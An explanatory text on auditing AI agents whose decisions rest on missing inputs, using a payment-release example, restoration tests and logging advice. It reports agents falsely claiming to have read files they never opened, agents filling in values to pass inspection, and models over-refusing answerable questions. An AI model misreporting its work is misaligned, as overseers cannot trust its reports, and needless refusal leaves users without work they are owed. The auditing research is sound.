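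Finally, an agent can fail to open a record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents' claims about what they read with transcripts of what they opened. One agent claimed to have read all 519 files in a backlog when it had left 413 unopened, including two with defects the researchers had planted. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files of proofs, said it had read all of them in full, and missed all three planted defects. The effect on the answer is the same as if a filter had removed the files, but here the agent is at fault because it had access and didn't look. These cases are also a reason not to rely on a model's claim that it read the invoice.

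### Silent and announced gaps

A *silent gap* leaves no sign in the context that anything is missing. An *announced gap* comes with a notice, such as "invoice.pdf could not be read".

Incomplete data can look complete. *SilentProbe* (2026) studies the *silent drop*, a well-formed and plausible response that breaks a condition stated in the request. For example, an agent might ask the ledger for 12 months of payments and receive only 30 days' worth because the interface ignored the dates. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, describes how a cut-off result or a missing label can pass from one program to the next and lead to a claim that goes beyond the evidence. In the ledger example, the agent could conclude that the company has never paid a supplier when the data show only that it made no payments to that supplier in those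 30 days.

Models sometimes treat missing information as evidence that nothing happened. In another example from Leung and colleagues, the question was how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing. A model can also make up the contents of a file it never received. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of a report by the AI company Anthropic on its own models, classes this as an *input hallucination*.

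If the context includes a notice that the invoice was unreadable, the model should report this or ask for a readable copy. Answering "release" without mentioning the notice is a model error, even though data were missing. In the variant case, the context contains the words "invoice attached" but no invoice, and the extraction software gave no warning. This is a weaker clue, but a careful clerk would probably still have asked where the invoice was, so the software and the model are both partly at fault.

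The model can flag a missing input only if the system lets it. If its instructions allow only "hold" or "release", it has to guess when it lacks the information to decide, and the person who wrote the instructions shares responsibility for the guess. Adding a third option, "cannot decide", with a line for what is missing, would reveal many gaps that otherwise go unnoticed.

A model sometimes states that information is missing and answers anyway. In one of the court cases that Leung and colleagues used, the model was asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence. It wrote that one man's sentence was not in the context, but still named the other defendant, who had received four years. That answer was wrong because the missing sentence was eight years.

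Much newer models do this too. One *Argo-Bench* task depends on how many location reports a courier app sent. The app sends them every half hour, but the company's records keep only the hourly ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. The benchmark gives no points for submitting nothing, so withholding the answer could not have improved the model's score. In a payments department, a model should hold back when an input is missing. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a reply on consequential decisions. A company can test that claim by sending the model a few deliberately unreadable invoices.

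### Restoring the missing input

To find out whether the missing invoice explains the decision, an investigator can work through five steps:

1. Search the stored context for the deciding fact, here the new account number.
2. Show the same context to a careful person who has not seen the folder, and ask what they would decide.
3. Run the model several times on the stored context as it stands.
4. Add the missing input and run the model the same number of times.
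5. Swap that input for an irrelevant file of equal length and repeat the runs.

Step 1 can rule out the manager's specific accusation within minutes. If the new number isn't in the context, the model could not have compared it with the old one. Step 2 needs someone new to the case, because anyone who knows about the fraud will find "invoice attached" more suspicious than they would have at the time. Step 3 shows whether the model usually answers "release" in this context or did so by chance this time.

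Step 4 is the *restoration test*, and step 5 is its control. The control is necessary because a longer context can change an answer by itself. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy fell as the context grew, even when the model had everything it needed. An extra attachment might also make the model more cautious whatever it contains. The control file should look like an invoice but contain no account number, so a delivery note is better than an old invoice. The effect is then:

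restoration effect = p(hold | delivered inputs and the missing input) − p(hold | delivered inputs and the irrelevant file)

With "hold" at 0.10 on the stored context, the results could look like this:

| "Hold" with the invoice | "Hold" with the irrelevant file | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | The missing invoice explains the release |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | The model fails to use the invoice even when it has it |
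| 0.50 | 0.10 | The model uses the invoice in only some runs, so restoring it would not be enough |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Any extra file leads to a hold, so the account number may not matter |

Even in the first row, the invoice might not have prevented a particular release, because the model still releases 10% of such payments when it has the invoice. Of 100 payments like this one, it would release about 90 without the invoice and 10 with it. The invoice would therefore have prevented at least 80 of the 90 releases, so the chance that it would have prevented this one is at least 89%.

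The investigator also has to decide how to restore the invoice. Typing out its text tests what the model would have done with a perfect copy. Running the scan through the newly installed OCR tests whether the repair works, which could fail if the OCR misreads a digit. It makes sense to do both, in that order. Either way, the restored file should go where the system would have put it, under its ordinary file name, because a label such as "missing invoice with changed bank details" would direct the model to the change.

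If several inputs are missing, restoring them one at a time can give the wrong result. Suppose the ledger query had also failed, and the model received only the email. Restoring the invoice alone leaves "hold" at 0.10, because there is no old number to compare with the new one. Restoring the payment history alone has no effect either. An investigator who stopped there would blame the model, but restoring both raises "hold" to 0.90. It is safer to restore everything that was missing and then remove items to see which ones mattered.

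### Whether the context was sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the question in step 2 into a label that software can assign. A context is *sufficient* if it holds all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The label depends only on the question and the context, so it can be assigned without knowing the right answer. A context can therefore count as sufficient even when the answer it supports is false. For example, a forged supplier letter confirming the new account might be enough for a definitive "release".

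The label also depends on the question the investigator asks. Invoice A and payment history T contradict each other about the supplier's account, so they are insufficient to show which account is right, but sufficient to decide whether to hold or release the payment, because the contradiction is the reason to hold it. The investigator should ask about the decision the model had to make.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand, marking whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of these labels. They then used Gemini to label questions from three public datasets, and recorded whether each model they tested answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. In one of the datasets, *MuSiQUE*, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

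The large models of the time did well with sufficient context, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. With insufficient context, they declined more often and gave more wrong answers, but were still right in 35% to 62% of cases. Joren and colleagues attributed most of these correct answers to what the models already knew, and some to yes-or-no questions that a model can guess.

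Most suppliers are honest, so a model that decides whether to hold or release payments could still be right about most of them by releasing them, even if it never received an invoice. A company that investigates only the payments that went wrong will therefore underestimate how often invoices fail to reach the model.

Giving the models documents also made them decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. The share fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the documents do answer some questions, but Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context at all makes a model more confident.

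The researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld the riskiest. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Blocking every answer that rests on insufficient context would discard correct answers too.

### How newer models respond to missing evidence

These 2024 models are now old. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, tested models from 2025 on questions about invented companies and products, which the models could not answer from memory. They asked 54 questions with the supporting documents, and then asked them again with only irrelevant documents. Six more questions came with contradictory or cut-off documents. The instructions told the models to say so when they lacked the evidence. These are some of the results in English:

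| Model | Correctly declined when the evidence was inadequate | Wrongly declined when the evidence was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 9% |
| o3 | 83% | 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was best at recognising inadequate evidence, but it also declined more than a third of the questions it had enough evidence to answer. A payments department using such a model would request many invoices it already had. The two columns cover only 60 and 54 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

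*HALC-Bench*, a test by the industry analyst Dilmegani (updated August 2026), asks models about a metric that does not appear in the document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence for the metric 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The payment case is probably harder, because the benchmark's question names the missing metric, whereas "hold or release?" doesn't mention an account number. The model has to work out what evidence the decision needs before it can notice that some is missing.

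Benchmark scoring can also count a missing input as a model error. In a test on research papers, Banerjee and colleagues found that five frontier models declined 24% to 40% of answerable questions when a search program chose the passages, and 13% to 18% when they received all the papers in full. The scoring counts these refusals as failures because one of the papers contains the answer. But when the search had missed the relevant passage, declining was the right response to the passages the model received.

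### Finding the stage that failed

Once the restoration test has shown that the missing invoice mattered, somebody still has to find out where the system lost it. Leung and colleagues sorted the errors of systems that search documents before answering into 16 types, which belong to four stages of processing:

| Stage | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | Passages too small, passages too large, linked text separated | A passage about typhoons says "the country", so a search for the Philippines misses it |
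| Searching | Needed passage missed, passages only loosely related, keywords matched but not the meaning | A question concerns two companies, and every passage found concerns one |
| Reranking (sorting the search results again) | Needed passage ranked too low, irrelevant passage ranked too high | The software finds a defendant's sentence but drops it before the model answers |
| Generating the answer | Answering without evidence, inventing content, relying on memory, leaving out details, misinterpreting, missing the point of the question, confusing dates, miscalculating | The model adds two figures that it should have kept apart |

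The first three stages come before the model writes its answer, but their errors don't always involve missing information. For example, passages that are too large can make the deciding fact hard to find among unrelated text. Error types can also occur together. A payment released because a search missed the invoice would count as both a missed passage and an answer without evidence, which fits the shared blame in the variant case.

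None of the list's 16 types covers faults in the document collection, such as a scan without text, a permission filter or a ledger that arrives late. A company would need to add a stage before the other four for fetching and converting files.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in systems that store notes from long conversations. It compares the original conversation, the stored notes, the notes retrieved for the question, and the answer, then assigns the error to the earliest stage that failed. If the needed fact is in storage but not among the retrieved notes, retrieval is at fault. Retrieval accounted for 63.8% of wrong answers to questions that the conversation did answer.

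An investigator can apply the same rule to the invoice by checking for the account number in the original file, then the extracted text, then the search results and finally the context. The repair is needed at the first place where the number is missing. This comparison can't show whether the model would have used the number if it had received it, so the investigator still needs to run the restoration test.

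### Blaming missing data for a misreading

Almost every folder has something missing, so a person who wants to excuse the model can usually find a gap. Suppose the email gives the new account number, as in the original case, and only the invoice does not reach the model. The model has E and T, which normally lead to "hold" with probability 0.90, but this time it answers "release". The team that runs the model finds the unreadable invoice and blames the scanner.

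Rerunning the stored context would show that they are wrong. If "hold" has a probability of 0.90, the model had the input it needed, and "release" was sampled despite its one-in-ten chance. If "hold" has a probability of 0.10 and restoring the invoice doesn't change that, the model is failing to use the numbers it has. A better scanner wouldn't help in either case.

Failures like this are common even in strong models. Every *Argo-Bench* task has a reference solution that uses only records available to the agent, so missing data can't explain a low score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. Many failed runs used sound methods on the wrong record or measured the wrong quantity. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses tasks built from real work at an AI startup, reports that agents often failed to find the key information in large uploaded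 files or lost it partway through a long job.

Supplying a document to a product doesn't prove that the model read the relevant part. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers from three document tools contained invented material. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which searches the documents and cites its sources. The researchers had supplied the documents, but tools like these may select passages before the model answers. Without a record of the selection, nobody can tell whether the model misread the relevant passage or never received it.

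Some cases fall between a missing input and a model error. Itai and colleagues split large tables into pieces, repeated the column headings in each piece and shuffled the pieces. Nearly all the models failed to extract the right data, and they often declined to answer although all the evidence was there. A ledger could reach a payment model split and shuffled in the same way. When restoring an input changes nothing, it is worth retrying the same content in a cleaner form, with the rows in order. If that raises "hold" to 0.90, the conversion software needs fixing.

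### What to log for a later rerun

None of these tests is possible unless somebody kept the evidence. For each decision, the company needs to store:

- the complete context of every model call, including the instructions, any images and the order of the documents
- the original files as they stood at the time, with the converter's version and any warnings
- each search and database query, the account that ran it, everything it returned and anything the software dropped afterwards
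- the date and time up to which the ledger was complete
- the model's identifier, its settings and its full reply, with probabilities if the provider supplies them.

A list of the calls an agent made is useful but incomplete. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that had to extract values from datasheets without the tools for navigating them or for cross-checking the result. The agents filled in values that would pass inspection. A detector that read only the recorded calls caught all 32 of these hidden failures with GPT-5.1 and all 21 with the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

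In two further tests, the calls succeeded but returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. A list of calls would look normal in both cases. It would also show the unreadable invoice as a file the system opened successfully, so the log has to include the text each call returned.

Privacy rules may require the company to mask account numbers in its logs. If it replaces every number with the same row of asterisks, the mismatch disappears and a rerun becomes useless. Giving each real number its own made-up replacement, used across all the documents, keeps the mismatch without revealing the accounts.

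Logs that weren't designed for reruns tend to lack something a rerun needs. Zhong and colleagues recovered 5,291 tasks from the startup's stored sessions and kept 852 (16%) for their benchmark. They checked whether they could find the original files and recover redacted details, and whether the task relied on a live network connection. They excluded other tasks for unrelated reasons such as length, so the startup may be able to rerun more than 16%.

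The model's name may also fail to identify the exact version used. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of coding models, lists the names that providers returned for the five models it tested. Only two of the five include a release date. One of the others, "deepseek-chat", is an alias that the provider can point at a different model. A dated name is therefore worth requesting wherever the provider offers one.

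### When the model version is no longer available

Providers eventually retire old model versions, sometimes before a dispute reaches an auditor. The auditor can still carry out steps 1 and 2, because neither requires the model.

A rerun on the successor model directly measures only the successor's behavior, but it is still worth starting with the stored context exactly as the old model received it. If the successor answers "hold" in most runs without the invoice, perhaps because it reacts to the absent attachment, it behaves differently from the old model, and adding the invoice back provides little evidence about the original decision. If it usually answers "release" and switches to "hold" once it has the invoice, that is moderate evidence that the old model would have done the same.

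Old logs can provide better evidence. Suppose that in the same months, the old model received both account numbers for 50 other payments and held 46 of them. If those payments were similar to this one in size and type, the auditor has good reason to think the model would have held this one too if it had received both numbers. This comparison requires logs of ordinary decisions as well as disputed ones.

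A company that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the model and the software that ran it. If a provider hosts the model, the company should run the restoration test on every disputed payment before the date the provider has announced for retiring the model.
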